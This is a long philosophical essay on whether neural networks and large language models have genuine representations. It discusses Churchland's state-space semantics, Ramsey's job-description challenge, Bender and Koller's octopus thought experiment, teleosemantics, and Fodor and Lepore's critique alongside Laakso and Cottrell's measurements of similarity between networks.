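The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce variable binding in a network that starts with random weights. How far the ability extends is less clear, because the 99.9% score is for programs with chains of the same lengths as in training, and Lake and Baroni's model failed just outside its training range. Wu and colleagues also could not trace part of the signal in the four-step programs, so their description of the mechanism is incomplete.

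### Implementation, and what it means for Churchland

Evidence from inside the models favours the second horn of the dilemma, on which networks succeed by implementing symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn required representations with meaningful parts and processes that respond to those parts. In Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, swapping only the tags reversed the model's answers, so the answers depended on the pairing as well as on the items. Wu and colleagues' network meets both requirements for names and values, so it is hard to maintain that these networks lack such structure.

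But they are imperfect implementations. Binding by position becomes unreliable in the middle of a list, and the small transformer uses a shortcut when it can. Describing that transformer simply as following variables would predict nearly all its answers but would be wrong about how it reaches many of them. The second horn's dismissal of networks as mere implementations depends on the assumption that the symbolic description already contains everything of psychological interest. That assumption is false if the vectors are needed to explain which mistakes a model makes and why.

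The experiments also involve rather simple structures. A tag connects a name to a country, and a chain of variables is a series of such connections. A language of thought should also allow one thought to be part of another while keeping its own structure, as in "Anna believes that John loves Mary". Millière and Buckner review other evidence that language models are sensitive to nested grammatical structure, but they leave open whether the models implement a classical architecture.

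The strongest reading of Churchland's claim now looks implausible for these models, because it leaves no room for sentence-like parts that affect the transformations. A weaker reading, that geometry explains thinking better than sentences and rules do, can be kept in a modified form. The tags and values are directions in an activation space, and the distances between tags affect how well a model keeps its pairs apart. But prototype regions and vector completion do not explain why the model connects Bob with Thailand, since any name can go with any country and the pairing does not depend on similarity.

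Binding by adding vectors is a small example of how geometry could account for grammar, as Churchland imagined in 1990. Networks learn to bind this way, which supports his view that a network can acquire its representations without anyone building them in. Every sufficiently large model in two families has turned out to use much the same tags, which weakens Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that any systematicity in a network would be a lucky accident.

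## The view that networks have no genuine representations

Churchland and the defenders of the language of thought disagree about the form of inner representations, but both assume that thinking operates on them. Churchland's account needs this assumption because a prototype region is a concept only if the vectors that fall in it are about something. Likewise, training can produce an accurate map only if the result is a map of something. Without representation, a network that completes a pattern has changed its state but has not drawn a conclusion that could be right or wrong.

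The philosopher William Ramsey argues that calling a network's inner states representations does nothing to explain what the network does. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller think that a system trained only on text cannot connect the text to the things it is about. According to the philosopher Quentin Ruyant, a language model does represent something, but only as a street map does, because people make and use it for that purpose.

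### Representations or relays?

Ramsey was a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, when researchers there were developing neural networks. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) recalls that when he asked how exactly the units or connections functioned as representations, people often shrugged and replied, "what else could they be doing?"

He published his doubts in 1997 and later built the book around what he calls the job-description challenge, which requires anyone who calls a physical state a representation to explain how it serves as one in the system. This differs from explaining why a representation has one content and not another. Philosophers had worked mostly on content and had paid little attention to what makes a state a representation at all.

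In Ramsey's view, classical computer models usually pass the test. For example, a program that works out how two people are related might store a family tree and follow the links between the names. The program gives correct answers because the stored structure is a model of the family, so an explanation that left this out would be incomplete. The review of *Representation Reconsidered* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions a psychological counterpart, Philip Johnson-Laird's theory that people reason with mental models.

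Networks usually fail the test, because theorists' reasons for calling their states representations are inadequate. One reason they give is that a state responds reliably to a certain kind of input and then affects other states. Ramsey calls this the receptor notion and thinks such states are better described as relay circuits. Another reason they give is that the weights as a whole contain the network's know-how. Ramsey replies that the weights only dispose the network to behave in certain ways, just as a rubber ball is disposed to bounce without representing bouncing.

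Two imaginary cars on an S-shaped track illustrate the difference. One has a rod that, when pushed in, turns the steering wheel the opposite way. The other has a rudder that moves along a groove, and the front wheels turn to match the rudder's direction. The rod only passes on a push, while the groove stands in for the track, since the car stays on course only if the two have the same shape.

The hidden layer of the sonar network looks more like the rod. An echo from the metal cylinder puts the layer into a state that activates the "mine" output, and someone who knows the weights can predict this without knowing that the state has anything to do with mines. Ramsey complained in 2017 that the representational theory of mind was turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind".

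Daniel Haybron replied to the 1997 paper in 2000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that even radical connectionist networks leave ample room for representations that explain behaviour. One reason for doubt is that the same weights store everything a network has learned, which makes it hard to attribute a particular output to any single item. Haybron thought we could still identify the stored information responsible. Feng and Steinhardt did something similar for activations when they swapped the binding tags, but their result shows only that the tags are causes. Ramsey can accept that, since altering a mere relay would also change the outcome.

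Churchland has a better answer, which starts from Ramsey's acceptance of models as genuine representations. Churchland claimed that hidden states respond to features of the input and also form a map, in which the distances between states match relations in some domain. A network that relies on this match resembles the car with the groove. The philosopher Nicholas Shea made a related proposal in 2007. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the relations between clusters of activation patterns, rather than the individual patterns, carry the content.

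Given this answer, Ramsey's challenge still counts against the sonar network, because its two regions have almost no arrangement for the network to use. The challenge is much weaker against a network whose later steps depend on the distances or directions among hundreds of states. Calling those states relays would leave out why the network gives correct outputs for cases that were not in its training data. Whether a particular network works this way is an empirical question, and Ramsey also considers it an open empirical question whether brains use representations.

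### The octopus on the telegraph line

Even if a language model's states represent something, they may represent only text. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of a language cannot learn the language's meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It does not know English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself, and its replies sound sensible.

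Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that knows which signals usually follow when a speaker mentions coconuts, but nothing seems to connect those signals to coconuts. If the speaker then invents a catapult and describes it, the octopus should not know how to respond. Bender and Koller think that language models are in the same position. They were asking about understanding, but Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that the example raises the same problem for representation.

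Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that an indirect connection may be enough. Cats cause people to write about cats, and their writing shapes the model's activations. A representation also doesn't have to be caused by what it represents. A drop in air pressure causes both a barometer reading and the coming storm, yet the reading represents the storm. A capable octopus could also form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion on whether the octopus represents the catapult, and the story doesn't describe what goes on inside the octopus, which one would need to know to decide.

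The thought experiment is more persuasive if the octopus only stores a huge number of messages and replies. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) reads Bender and Koller as treating language models roughly like look-up tables, and cites a 2024 paper by Titus as another argument for a similar view. A look-up table lists inputs with their outputs, as a printed multiplication table does. A multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. If language models work this way, they should fail on inputs unlike those in their training data.

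### What training selects for

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a vector could be about dogs or rainstorms if a model has learned only from text. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had asked the same about the symbols in classical programs. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a form of teleosemantics. They think a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and if evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information.

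They argue that text meets the first condition because people who live in the world wrote it. Most people know about quarks and ancient cities only through books, diagrams and what others tell them, although a language model depends on such sources for everything. The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word whether or not the sentence is true. Post-training can reward accurate answers, and accuracy depends on how things are. If a state survives this training because it helps the model answer truthfully about dogs, it represents something about dogs.

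Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that pretraining is sometimes enough. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may need to keep track of the board. They also deny that adding a camera or a robot body automatically solves the problem, since a model trained on images might represent only patterns of pixels. Some recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, are better candidates for genuine representation, because their training connects their sensory input with whether their actions succeed.

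Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the Brains Blog, objected that people also tune industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour. For example, an engineer may adjust a controller until its response to a temperature reading keeps an oven's temperature steady. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, the controller's state seems to represent the temperature. They could accept this, since they do not think that having representations requires a mind, understanding or consciousness. But Churchland would then need more than their theory provides, because he wants states that can take part in thinking.

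*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) uses teleosemantics to reach a different conclusion. It argues that activation vectors in a pretrained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning makes them represent human beliefs instead of the world. People who rate answers reward what they believe to be true, so if they all shared a mistake, training would favour states that matched it.

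This is a serious objection to relying on ratings, but it may also rule out representations that we accept as genuine. A schoolteacher marks answers by her own beliefs, yet we do not conclude that her pupils' thoughts about volcanoes are really about her. Pupils also have other evidence and can discover that the teacher is wrong. Some training gives models a similar check. When a program runs a model's code to see if it works, or a robot is rewarded only if the cup reaches the shelf, success does not depend on anyone's opinion. The answer to the objection may therefore differ between models, and between subjects within one model.

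### Using a correspondence

Williams approaches the problem through structural correspondence, a match between relations among inner states and relations among things outside. This is close to Churchland's own view, and Williams cites him among those who have applied such theories to artificial networks. But structural correspondences are everywhere, even where nothing is represented. The distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but nobody would say the frog represents the asteroids.

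On Williams's account, a correspondence contributes to content only if the system exploits it. This requires, first, that processing respond to the inner relations. If nerve cells differed slightly in colour, the colours might line up with something in the environment, but they would fail this condition because no process in the brain responds to them. Second, the match between the inner relations and the outside structure must help to explain why the system succeeds at its tasks.

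Place cells in a rat's brain seem to meet both requirements. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations strongly excite one another. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short path before the rat moves. The plan works because the connections match the layout of the surroundings.

Colour words are a test case for language models. A model's vectors for these words partly match the similarities between the colours, but people also use words for similar colours in similar ways. The model may rely only on the match with word use, and the match with the colours may be incidental. Since its inputs and outputs are all text, its success might seem to depend on text alone.

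Williams answers that this depends on the task, which training history determines. Frogs, for instance, kept snapping at small dark things because this caught them flies, so their task is to catch flies. A model that has only been pretrained has the task of continuing text. Training on human ratings can also give it the task of answering correctly, which it can fail at even when its answer is the most likely continuation. Its outputs are still words, but their success depends on more than words. Similarly, if the islander kept trying the octopus's advice about coconuts and the octopus learned from the results, real coconuts would affect what it learned.

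A pretrained model might also use a map of the world to predict text. To test this, Williams proposes changing a layer's geometry in two ways. One change would strengthen its match with actual capitals, such as Canberra for Australia, and the other would strengthen its match with common word associations, which may favour Sydney. The change that improves performance more would indicate which correspondence the model uses. In the closest experiment Williams discusses, researchers changed only the match with real geography.

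This standard is more demanding than Churchland's talk of maps suggests. It can also defend him against Ramsey, because if processing uses a relation and the relation's accuracy explains success, the relation plays a role that a mere relay does not.

### Models as maps for people

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant draws on the philosophy of science to ask what determines the target a model represents. Ruyant concludes that norms of appropriate use do, and that makers, institutions and established practice set these norms. Ruyant rejects similarity as the answer because a very inaccurate map of a city is still a map of that city. Ruyant also rejects the user's intentions, because if they determined the target, nobody could misuse a map. Someone who tries to find the way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing it, because the map represents Lisbon whatever the user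 has in mind.

The makers of a language model remove insults and poor writing from the training text, then tune the model to produce helpful replies. According to Ruyant, the resulting model represents a class of texts that its makers define as "appropriate". On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction, and the model helps the user imagine how such a conversation would go. The fiction can have real results, as when someone sends an email that the model drafted. Engineers likewise use a model to imagine a bridge before they build it.

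Ruyant gives several reasons for thinking that the target is text and not the world. Some models split "undesired" into the tokens "und", "es" and "ired", which do not stand for parts of anything in the world. Developers train the models on text and call them language models. The argument from tokens is weak, because the letter "d" does not stand for part of a dog either, yet people use written English to represent dogs. The name is not much better evidence. As for training, developers also tune models for factual accuracy, and many people use them to find things out. Ruyant thinks people misuse a model, with vendors' encouragement, when they treat its output as a description of the world. But if developers and established practice set the norms, it is not obvious that this is misuse.

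Ruyant's theory concerns what a whole model represents for the people who use it, whereas Churchland's claim concerns what inner states do for the system that has them. A rat can use its own place cells to find a route, but a paper map needs a person to read it. A language model could be a tool for producing appropriate text and also contain states that represent cities. Ruyant allows that a model's parts may resemble the structure of a language even if users do not rely on the resemblance. His argument therefore counts against the idea that a chatbot's words are assertions about the world, but does not show that its activations have no content of their own.

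### The positive case, theory by theory

Goldstein and Levinstein collect conditions from five theories of representation, without choosing among the theories, and argue that language models meet each condition.

Informational theories require inner states to carry information about the world, and probes can read features of the world off a model's activations. Jerry Fodor required representations to cause behaviour, and interventions on activations change a model's output in the expected way. Fodor also required representations to interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence that they do so in language models includes a study in which Musker and Pavlick asked GPT-4 whether various objects counted as, for example, a mop. People consider both an object's physical features and its intended purpose, but give the purpose less weight once they know the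 physical details. GPT-4's judgments followed much the same pattern.

Structural theories require relations among the states to mirror relations in the world. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, with examples of how to describe its position. After seeing only northerly and easterly examples, the model could also identify positions to the south and west. Its concepts of direction were apparently connected, so that learning how some applied to the grid was enough for it to apply the others. Teleosemantic theories require a history of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training provides one, because it keeps the weights that reduce error. Training does not change weights at random, as mutation changes genes, but they see no reason why this should matter.

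They conclude that language models have robust representations of the world, but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. They also report contrary evidence. Some models that learn "A is B" cannot use "B is A". A network trained on the board game Othello seems to choose moves partly by thousands of narrow rules, although it also keeps track of the board.

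The argument has two gaps. First, the evidence for the different conditions comes from different models. Finding informative states in one model and humanlike judgments in another does not show that any single state meets every condition. The Othello network comes closest, since the evidence about its board states covers information, causes and, to some extent, reasoning. Second, showing that training selects states does not establish what it selects them to track, which is the point *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* disputes.

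Yetman instead proposes a single set of conditions. A state R of a system represents a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman claims that these conditions are jointly sufficient, not that every representation must meet them.

The formula for information is

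I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z)

where H(R) measures the uncertainty about R, in bits, and H(R|z) is the uncertainty that remains once z is known. Suppose that half of a model's prompts are about France, and that a certain state occurs in 90% of those and 10% of the others. Without knowing the topic, one has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the state will occur. Knowing the topic reduces this to about 0.47 bits, so the state carries about 0.53 bits of information about the topic. The topic carries exactly as much information about the state, although it does not represent the state, so the other conditions have to supply the direction.

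Behaviour is "robust" if it continues when circumstances change a little. A driver can use a map of Toronto to navigate robustly, but someone who soaks up spilled milk with it is not using its information about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink at the printing works, but it does not represent the ink for a driver whose behaviour has nothing to do with ink.

Yetman mainly argues that look-up tables cannot explain some of what models do. When researchers trained the Othello network without a quarter of the possible courses of play, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on games from the full range. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 the codes and names of colours from one part of the spectrum and tested it on colours from another part. The correct name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. The model scored 36% when they reassigned the names systematically,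 so that each code had an unfamiliar name but the relations between colours stayed the same, and 13% when they shuffled the names at random.

These results are good evidence that the model is not just a look-up table. Yetman recognises that they do not directly show that representations produced them. A driver who reaches a school by an unfamiliar route may have a map, but may also have tried every street or followed a rule that happened to work, such as taking every second right turn. Researchers therefore have to look inside the model to find out whether it uses representations. Yetman also takes no position on whether models represent the world or only text, so the argument is a better reply to Ramsey than to Bender and Koller.

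### When is a vector wrong?

Suppose a user asks a post-trained model which country Paris is in, and it answers "Spain". Suppose also that later layers determine the country from two numbers in the activation vector for "Paris". These numbers are normally near (1, 0) for French cities and near (0, 1) for Spanish ones. For Paris they are usually (0.9, 0.1), but this time they are (0.1, 0.9).

This state is not unusual in itself, since it is only 0.14 from the centre of the Spanish region and would be correct for Seville. A damaged model might instead produce (5, −7), which is more than 8 away from both centres, and then output gibberish. That state would be very unusual, but it would not be false about anything in particular.

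A model can encode the content "Paris is in Spain" without being in error, since it has to encode that content to answer "no" when a user asks whether Paris is in Spain. The encoding is a misrepresentation only if it also has the function of determining where the model places Paris, so that it affects, for instance, which language the model recommends learning before a visit.

Information alone cannot explain how the state could be wrong. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state, it is certain to be so, which means no state can carry false information. A looser definition allows exceptions to a correlation, but an exception is not in itself a mistake. Structural correspondence helps a little more, because moving Paris within the model's arrangement makes that arrangement a worse match for Europe. But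 the new arrangement would perfectly match some imaginary continent, so one still has to explain why Europe is the standard.

Teleosemantics can explain why the state is a misrepresentation. If training preserved the mechanism that sorts cities because it put them in their actual countries, and so led to correct answers, the mechanism has failed at what training selected it to do. But the Paris example cannot settle whether the standard is the world, people's beliefs or what texts usually say, because "Spain" is wrong by all three. The standards differ in other cases. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. In the Australian case, most texts might name Sydney as the capital while the people who rate answers know it is Canberra.

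| Model's answer | Judged by likely text | Judged by raters' beliefs | Judged by the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in Spain | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Australia's capital is Sydney | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Poland's capital is Warsaw, just after the move | Right | Right | Wrong |

In the Polish case, the model's answer is wrong about the world only if its training gave it the task of tracking the world. There would be reason to think it did if developers corrected the raters when they got the facts wrong, but not if the ratings only ever followed opinion. The example also depends on the state having a familiar meaning, such as "in Spain". Coelho Mollo and Millière think that models may have contents that match no human concept. If so, it could be hard to say what such a state misrepresents, even if it does misrepresent something.

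### What Churchland would lose

Ruyant's view would not affect Churchland's theory of human thought, because brains have no makers who set norms for their use. It would weaken Brown's application of the theory to language models only if representing something for users were the only way a model could represent anything.

If language models represent only text or human beliefs, Churchland's theory of brains is again unaffected, since brains have senses and bodies. Brown would have to give up the claim that a model's activation space is a model of the world. He could still say that the space maps something and that the model reasons about what the space maps. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* even argues that understanding does not require states directed at the world. Churchland thought sentences capture only part of the richer brain states behind them, so he might not have been surprised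 if a system trained on sentences learned mostly about sentences.

Ramsey's conclusion would be far more damaging, because it applies to brains as well if they work as Churchland thought. A science of the mind without representations would support his eliminative materialism, as Ramsey notes, because folk psychology is committed to beliefs, which are representations. But Churchland would lose the theory he wanted to replace folk psychology with, since there would be no concepts in activation space and no maps that experience makes more accurate.

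Vector processing could explain a good deal even if it involved no representations. Ramsey thinks many of the theories he criticises might work once their supporters stop calling the inner states representations. The crab's nerve sheets would still bring its claw to the food, and an engineer could describe them as a control system. Ramsey adds that such theories would resemble those of behaviourists like Clark Hull, who also proposed inner states between stimulus and response.

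A step in reasoning can be good or bad. Inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q" is good because it preserves truth. States that are not about anything cannot be true or false, so a network could pass through them in any order without making a mistake. An account of vector processing without representation might therefore explain behaviour, but it could not explain reasoning.

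## Can position in an activation space fix meaning?

In Churchland's state-space semantics, an activation vector gets its meaning from its position relative to other vectors. "Dog" and "wolf" are close in meaning, for example, because the vectors for dogs and wolves lie close together. Jerry Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore attacked the theory in their 1992 book *Holism*, and the two sides argued about it until 1999.

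The theory appealed partly because sameness of meaning had proved very hard to define. A vet and her young son both have the concept of a dog, but the vet has many beliefs about dogs her son lacks. To show that they share the concept, one would have to separate the beliefs that define it from those that are merely about dogs. W. V. Quine had cast doubt on this distinction in 1951, as Fonseca explains in *De uma semântica conceptual para uma neurosemântica*, a study of the dispute. But if every belief counts, hardly any two people share a concept. Many philosophers hoped to avoid the problem by settling for similar meanings instead of identical ones, and Churchland seemed to have made similarity measurable as distance in activation space.

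### The challenge of 1992

Distance is defined only between points in the same space. The distance between (3, 4) and (6, 8) is 5, but there is no defined distance between (3, 4) and (6, 8, 1), because the second point has an extra coordinate. Two people almost certainly have different numbers of nerve cells, so it has no clear meaning to say that their brains are in "the same position". Equal numbers would not help much, because the first cell in one brain may respond to something quite different from the first cell in the other.

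Fodor and Lepore concluded that Churchland had to say when two dimensions count as the same. They took the relevant dimensions to be meaningful ones, such as nose width in a space of faces, so he would have to say when two dimensions have the same meaning. They called this "just the old semantic identity problem back again", in a passage quoted in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998).

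The dimensions raise other difficulties, which Fodor and Lepore (1999) discussed again at the end of the exchange, in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*. One can place apples in a space of colours, since typical apples are red, but one could equally place red in a space of fruits, and the geometry gives no reason to prefer either. It is also unclear where the dimensions get their own meanings. If "dog" means what it does partly because of its position on a dimension of furriness, that dimension cannot get its meaning from "dog". If the dimension instead gets its meaning from the furry things that cause activity along it, then "dog" could get its meaning from dogs in the same way, and the position of "dog" would contribute nothing to its meaning.

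Their third difficulty concerns differences in what people know. Someone who knows that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara can place Nebraska on a dimension of nearness to Guadalajara, but someone who has never heard of Guadalajara has no such dimension. The theory has no account of how much two people's knowledge can differ in this way before their concepts of Nebraska stop being similar.

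Churchland could avoid much of this by allowing only sensory properties as dimensions. People with the same sense organs would then have the same space, and causes in the world would give each dimension its meaning. Fodor and Lepore suspected that he tacitly relied on this idea, a form of empiricism about concepts, which they thought plainly false. *Empiricism and State Space Semantics* (2012) is a rare defence of this approach. It argues that empiricism is more workable than either side supposed, but that it raises further concerns about Churchland's theory.

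### Churchland gives up the axes

In 1996, according to Fonseca, Churchland replied that connectionism was not an attempt to solve Fodor and Lepore's problem, because their problem was about language and he was describing a kind of cognition found throughout the animal kingdom. In 1998 he took on the problem, accepting that his earlier account might have contained a sort of empiricism, and that people's brains differ too much in their wiring and numbers of cells for that account to work.

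Churchland's new proposal made the axes unimportant. A point gets its content partly from its position relative to all the other contentful points in the space, and partly from its causal relations to "stable and objective macrofeatures of the external environment" (quoted in Shea 2003, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*).

Churchland imagined two networks that learn to sort photographs of faces into four families. Each develops four prototype points, one per family. The point for the Hatfield family may lie in different places in the two spaces, because the networks started with different weights or saw the photographs in a different order. But the four points are the corners of a solid, and if the two solids have the same shape, the networks organise the families in the same way. This holds even if one network has more units, because a solid can keep its shape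 in a space with more dimensions, just as a paper triangle keeps its shape when held up in a room.

### Laakso and Cottrell's measurements

Churchland could now say what makes two spaces match. To measure the match, he relied on a method from Cottrell, who had built the face network, and Aarre Laakso. They feed the same items to both networks and record the activation vector each item produces. They then calculate the distance between every pair of vectors within each network and correlate the two lists of distances. Because they never compare a point in one network directly with a point in the other, the networks can have different numbers of units.

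For example, suppose a network with two hidden units places three items at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). The distances between them are 3, 4 and 5. A second network has three hidden units and places the same items at (1, 1, 1), (1, 7, 1) and (1, 1, 9), so the corresponding distances are 6, 8 and 10. The first list differs from its average by −1, 0 and 1, and the second by −2, 0 and 2. The correlation is therefore

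(2 + 0 + 2)/√(2 × 8) = 1

which is the highest possible score. The second network's triangle is twice as large as the first's, but it has the same shape.

Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The original data recorded the light from each sample at 61 wavelengths. In the first experiment, they kept 12 of these measurements and encoded them in three ways: as decimals, as strings of binary digits and as overlapping bumps of activity. A fourth encoding gave only the sample's serial number. They thought of the encodings as the sense organs of different species. They trained five networks on each encoding, all with three hidden units. In the second experiment, they used only the serial numbers and the decimals, with all 61 wavelengths, and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one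 or two hidden units failed to learn the task.

| What they compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, different starting weights | Above 0.87 |
| Decimal, binary and bump encodings with one another | Above 0.8 |
| Same encoding, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Decimals with serial numbers, second experiment | About 0.3 |
| A network's hidden layer with its own input | 0.23 (decimals), 0.33 (serial numbers) |

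The third row directly answers the 1992 challenge. Networks with different numbers of dimensions can arrange the same samples in nearly the same way, and the similarity can be measured. The last row shows that the networks did not simply copy the arrangement of their inputs.

The evidence about different species is weaker. Before any learning, the decimal encoding already had a correlation of nearly 1 with the bumps and about 0.6 with the binary digits. Only the serial numbers were really a different sense organ, and in the second experiment the correlation between those networks and the others fell to about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training. The samples were numbered in order of colour, so the serial numbers contained some information about which samples belonged together, but they left out the light measurements from which the other networks learned.

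The high scores may also be due in good part to the five labels that every network had to learn. Suppose two networks each map all the samples of each colour to a single point, so that about a fifth of all pairs have a distance of 0, while the distances between colours vary by about 20% around their average. Even if the two networks arrange the five colours independently, the correlation between their distances will be around 0.8, because both put the same samples together. Two networks can therefore score highly because they sort things into the same groups, even if they relate those groups to each other differently.

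Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended the method to compare the relations between categories explicitly. Networks that sorted colours developed consistent arrangements that matched people's judgments of which colours are alike. In networks that recognised faces, the relations between categories could vary from one network to another, and sometimes seemed to reflect something artificial rather than how similar the faces look. Colours have a strong similarity structure of their own, but placing one person nearer to a second than to a third does little to help a network that only has to tell people apart. Churchland's face example therefore depends on more than the networks learning the same task.

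### Three towns with the same distances

Three towns that lie 6, 8 and 10 km apart match the first network's distances as well as the second network does, again with a correlation of 1. Nobody would conclude that the network represents the towns, or that the towns represent colours. When two sets of things have the same arrangement, that alone does not determine what either set represents.

The score also misses some differences in shape. Distances of 13, 14 and 15 have a correlation of 1 with 3, 4 and 5, since adding 10 to every number does not affect a correlation, yet a triangle with sides of 13, 14 and 15 is nearly equilateral. According to Shea, Laakso and Cottrell's fuller study, published in 2000, compared only the order of the distances, from the closest pair to the most distant. That measure ignores even more of the shape.

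Three items are too few for a fair test. The 627 colour samples form 196,251 pairs, and a random set of towns is very unlikely to match the distances for all of them. But the researchers also label every point with the colour sample that caused it, so they know which points in the two networks correspond before they compare any distances. The measure therefore relies on the second part of Churchland's theory, the causal relations to the environment. This doesn't count against a theory with two parts, but the correlations do not show that geometry alone fixes reference.

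### What Fodor and Lepore said to this

Fodor and Lepore accused Churchland of confusing two kinds of space. The dimensions of a semantic space stand for properties, such as the width of a nose, while those of a neural space stand for the activity of cells. Laakso and Cottrell had compared neural spaces. Fodor and Lepore thought this work concerned how creatures with different numbers of cells could be in similar brain states, and that a further argument was needed to show that similar brain states have similar contents.

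Their main example is two people with different concepts of a rock. One person's space has three dimensions, for hardness, colour and weight. The other's adds a fourth, for how alive things are, and this person thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. The two may agree about rocks on all three shared dimensions, yet their concepts of a rock do not seem similar.

This objection works against comparing only the shared dimensions, which is how Fodor and Lepore read Churchland, but not against Laakso and Cottrell's method, which calculates each distance from all of a network's units. If the second person believes that rocks are alive, rocks should lie closer to animals in that person's space than in the first person's, and the correlation between the two sets of distances will fall. Shea similarly replies that Fodor and Lepore still treat each unit as having its own meaning, which Churchland's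 new theory no longer requires.

Another of their examples is harder to answer. Suppose a pattern of activity in a small brain makes the animal flee. If the same cells, with the same connections among themselves, were part of a larger brain, the same pattern might have a different effect or none, depending on which other cells received it. The distances between the group's patterns of activity would be unchanged. Comparing distances therefore leaves out what the rest of the system does with a state, which on many theories matters to what the state means.

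### Similarity, truth and reference

Fodor and Lepore also argued that a measure of similar meaning would be of little use even if Churchland had one. They held that a theory of meaning should say when a sentence is true. For example, "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. A theory that linked "is dead" to a range of similar properties, rather than to the property of being dead, could get this wrong. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is rather similar to being dead, so the theory could count "Nixon is dead" as true while Nixon was still alive.

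Settling for approximate truth does not help. Dogs are similar to cats, but it is not even roughly true that dogs are cats. Things are always similar in some respect, and whether a similarity matters depends on which respect it is. For the same reason, Fodor and Lepore thought that similar contents could not explain what people do. An imitation diamond is made to be as similar to a diamond as possible, but someone who wants a diamond will not be satisfied with it. A landscape with a tiger in it may look much like the same landscape without one, but people who notice the tiger will act differently.

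The tiger is the weakest of these examples. Two pictures that differ in only a few pixels can produce very different vectors in a later layer, because learning separates the cases an animal needs to distinguish. The relevant distance is in the animal's own activation space, where the two landscapes may be far apart.

Churchland can also resist part of the argument about Nixon, because he does not have to link "is dead" to a range of properties. A region of an activation space could stand for exactly the property of being dead, and similarity could serve only to compare one person's regions with another's. But something must then determine that the region stands for being dead rather than for being either dead or nearly dead. Distances between regions do not determine this, so he has to rely on causes, training, or how well the whole space fits the world. He must also explain how the truth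 of a sentence depends on its parts, which brings back the need for sentence-like structure.

Fonseca thinks the two sides were largely addressing different questions. Fodor and Lepore wanted a theory of the meaning of sentences and of thoughts structured like sentences. Churchland was at his best when he described something more basic, which simple animals also have, and he went wrong when he claimed to satisfy Fodor and Lepore's requirements as well. Fonseca's view seems right about the crab and its eye angles. It is less helpful for applying Churchland's theory to language models, because these systems produce sentences, and people want to know whether the sentences are true.

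### The reply from maps

Churchland returned to the subject in *Plato's Camera*, where he compared an activation space to a map and argued that a map represents its domain as a whole. A dot on a road map stands for a particular town because of its place among the other dots, lines and curves, which together match the layout of a region. The dot itself does not resemble the town and need not be caused by it. In his account, the senses work like a moving marker that shows the person's current position on the map.

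The three towns seem less of a problem on this view. An unlabeled map with three dots fits countless places, but an unlabeled map with 3,000 streets fits only one city. A good overall fit also explains how a map can be mistaken. If 2,999 streets are in the right place and one is not, the map is wrong about that street, because no other city fits the map better.

However, this reply needs a restriction on which relations count. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928, against a theory of Bertrand Russell's, that any collection with enough members has any given structure if we can choose the relations freely. For example, 3,000 grains of sand have the same structure as the 3,000 streets if we invent a suitable relation between the grains. Distance between streets is a more natural relation, and Churchland can insist on natural relations that affect what the network experiences, but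 that appeals to causes again.

Some maps also fit their domain equally well in more than one way. If four towns form a square, a map of them can be rotated or flipped without changing the distances between its points, so the distances alone cannot show which point stands for which town. Laakso and Cottrell's measure is likewise unaffected by rotation and reflection. If part of an activation space had this kind of symmetry, only something outside the geometry could determine which state represented what.

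### People who know different things

Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, argued that Churchland could not use Laakso and Cottrell's networks to answer the Nebraska example, because those networks all learned from the same samples, whereas people learn from different ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with the concept of a grandmother. People's grandmothers have different names, looks and characters, so the concept will probably occupy a different position in each person's space.

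Suppose that Ann's grandmother was a nurse and Ben's was a baker. In Ann's space, "grandmother" is 1 unit from "nurse" and 5 from "baker". In Ben's, these distances are reversed. "Nurse" and "baker" are 5 apart in both spaces. The correlation between Ann's distances (1, 5, 5) and Ben's (5, 1, 5) is −0.5, although Ann and Ben understand each other well when they talk about grandmothers.

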